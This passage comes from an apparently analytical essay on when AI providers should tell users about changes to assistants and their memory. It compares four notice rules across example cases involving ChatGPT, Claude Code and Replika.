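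Delaying notice doesn't solve the problem of protecting trade secrets, because a method may be as valuable next year as it is now. But users need to know how a change will affect them, and a provider can usually explain that without revealing how the change works. Anthropic's competitors would have learned very little from a one-line notice of the pruning. A new filter for dangerous requests is harder to describe safely, since details could help people evade it. Even then, the provider could announce that it had tightened its rules on certain subjects.

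Writing a dated line about a planned change takes very little work compared with making the change. A company can also keep more demanding records. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, which runs models for developers and labels each version with a code computed from its contents. Anyone who keeps the code can later check whether the version has changed.

Reporting individual memory edits takes more work than announcing a new memory system. The software would have to compare each user's memory before and after a rewrite, judge which differences mattered, and describe them. Users would also have up to about 130 messages a year to read. This burden is a good reason not to announce every edit, but it is not a good reason to leave a new memory system unannounced.

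### The four rules applied to five changes

| Change | Every change | Material changes | Harmful changes only | Published limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT puts a finished trip into the past tense | Notice | No notice | No notice | No notice, if the limits allow updates to dates |
| A background rewrite drops the vegetarian's diet | Notice | Notice, if she relies on it | Notice, if the provider detects the loss and considers it harmful | Notice, if the limits protect diets |
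| ChatGPT starts drawing on all past chats (2025) | Notice | Notice | No notice, if OpenAI sees only an improvement | Notice, unless the limits already allowed it |
| Claude Code prunes old reasoning (2026) | Notice | Notice | Notice only once Anthropic finds the harm | The limit published beforehand; notice once Anthropic finds that the bug exceeded it |
| ChatGPT sends one sensitive message to a different model (2025) | Notice at each switch | Notice of the system; each switch is debatable | Probably no notice | The system published beforehand; no notice at each switch |

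All four rules would have required notice of Replika's update, which was large, harmful to many users and outside any limits the company could sensibly have published. The rules give different results for changes that are small, automatic or meant as improvements, and most changes to an assistant's memory are at least one of these.

The harm-only rule would not have required Anthropic to announce the pruning in Claude Code until it found the bug, because the company intended the change to save users money and expected no damage. The European ban on hiding an update's negative effects has the same gap. The harm-only rule also lets the provider decide what counts as an improvement. When ChatGPT began using all past chats, many people probably welcomed it, but someone who had once asked about an embarrassing rash might have wanted to delete that chat first.

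Published limits would have worked better in the Claude Code case. If Anthropic had announced that it would clear old reasoning only once after a user had been away for an hour, clearing it on every turn would have clearly breached that limit, and Anthropic would have had to report the breach as soon as it found out.

The material-change rule and published limits differ most in how they treat the vegetarian's diet. Under the material-change rule, the provider would have to judge each edit by how much that user relied on the entry, which it usually can't know. With published limits, it decides once which kinds of entries to protect, and a program can check every edit against the list. This is far more practical for automatic edits, but it will miss unusual cases. A user who has dialysis on Thursdays might depend on the entry "No meetings on Thursdays", which a list of diets, allergies and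 medicines wouldn't cover. She could protect the entry herself if the provider let users mark memories that it must not change without telling them.
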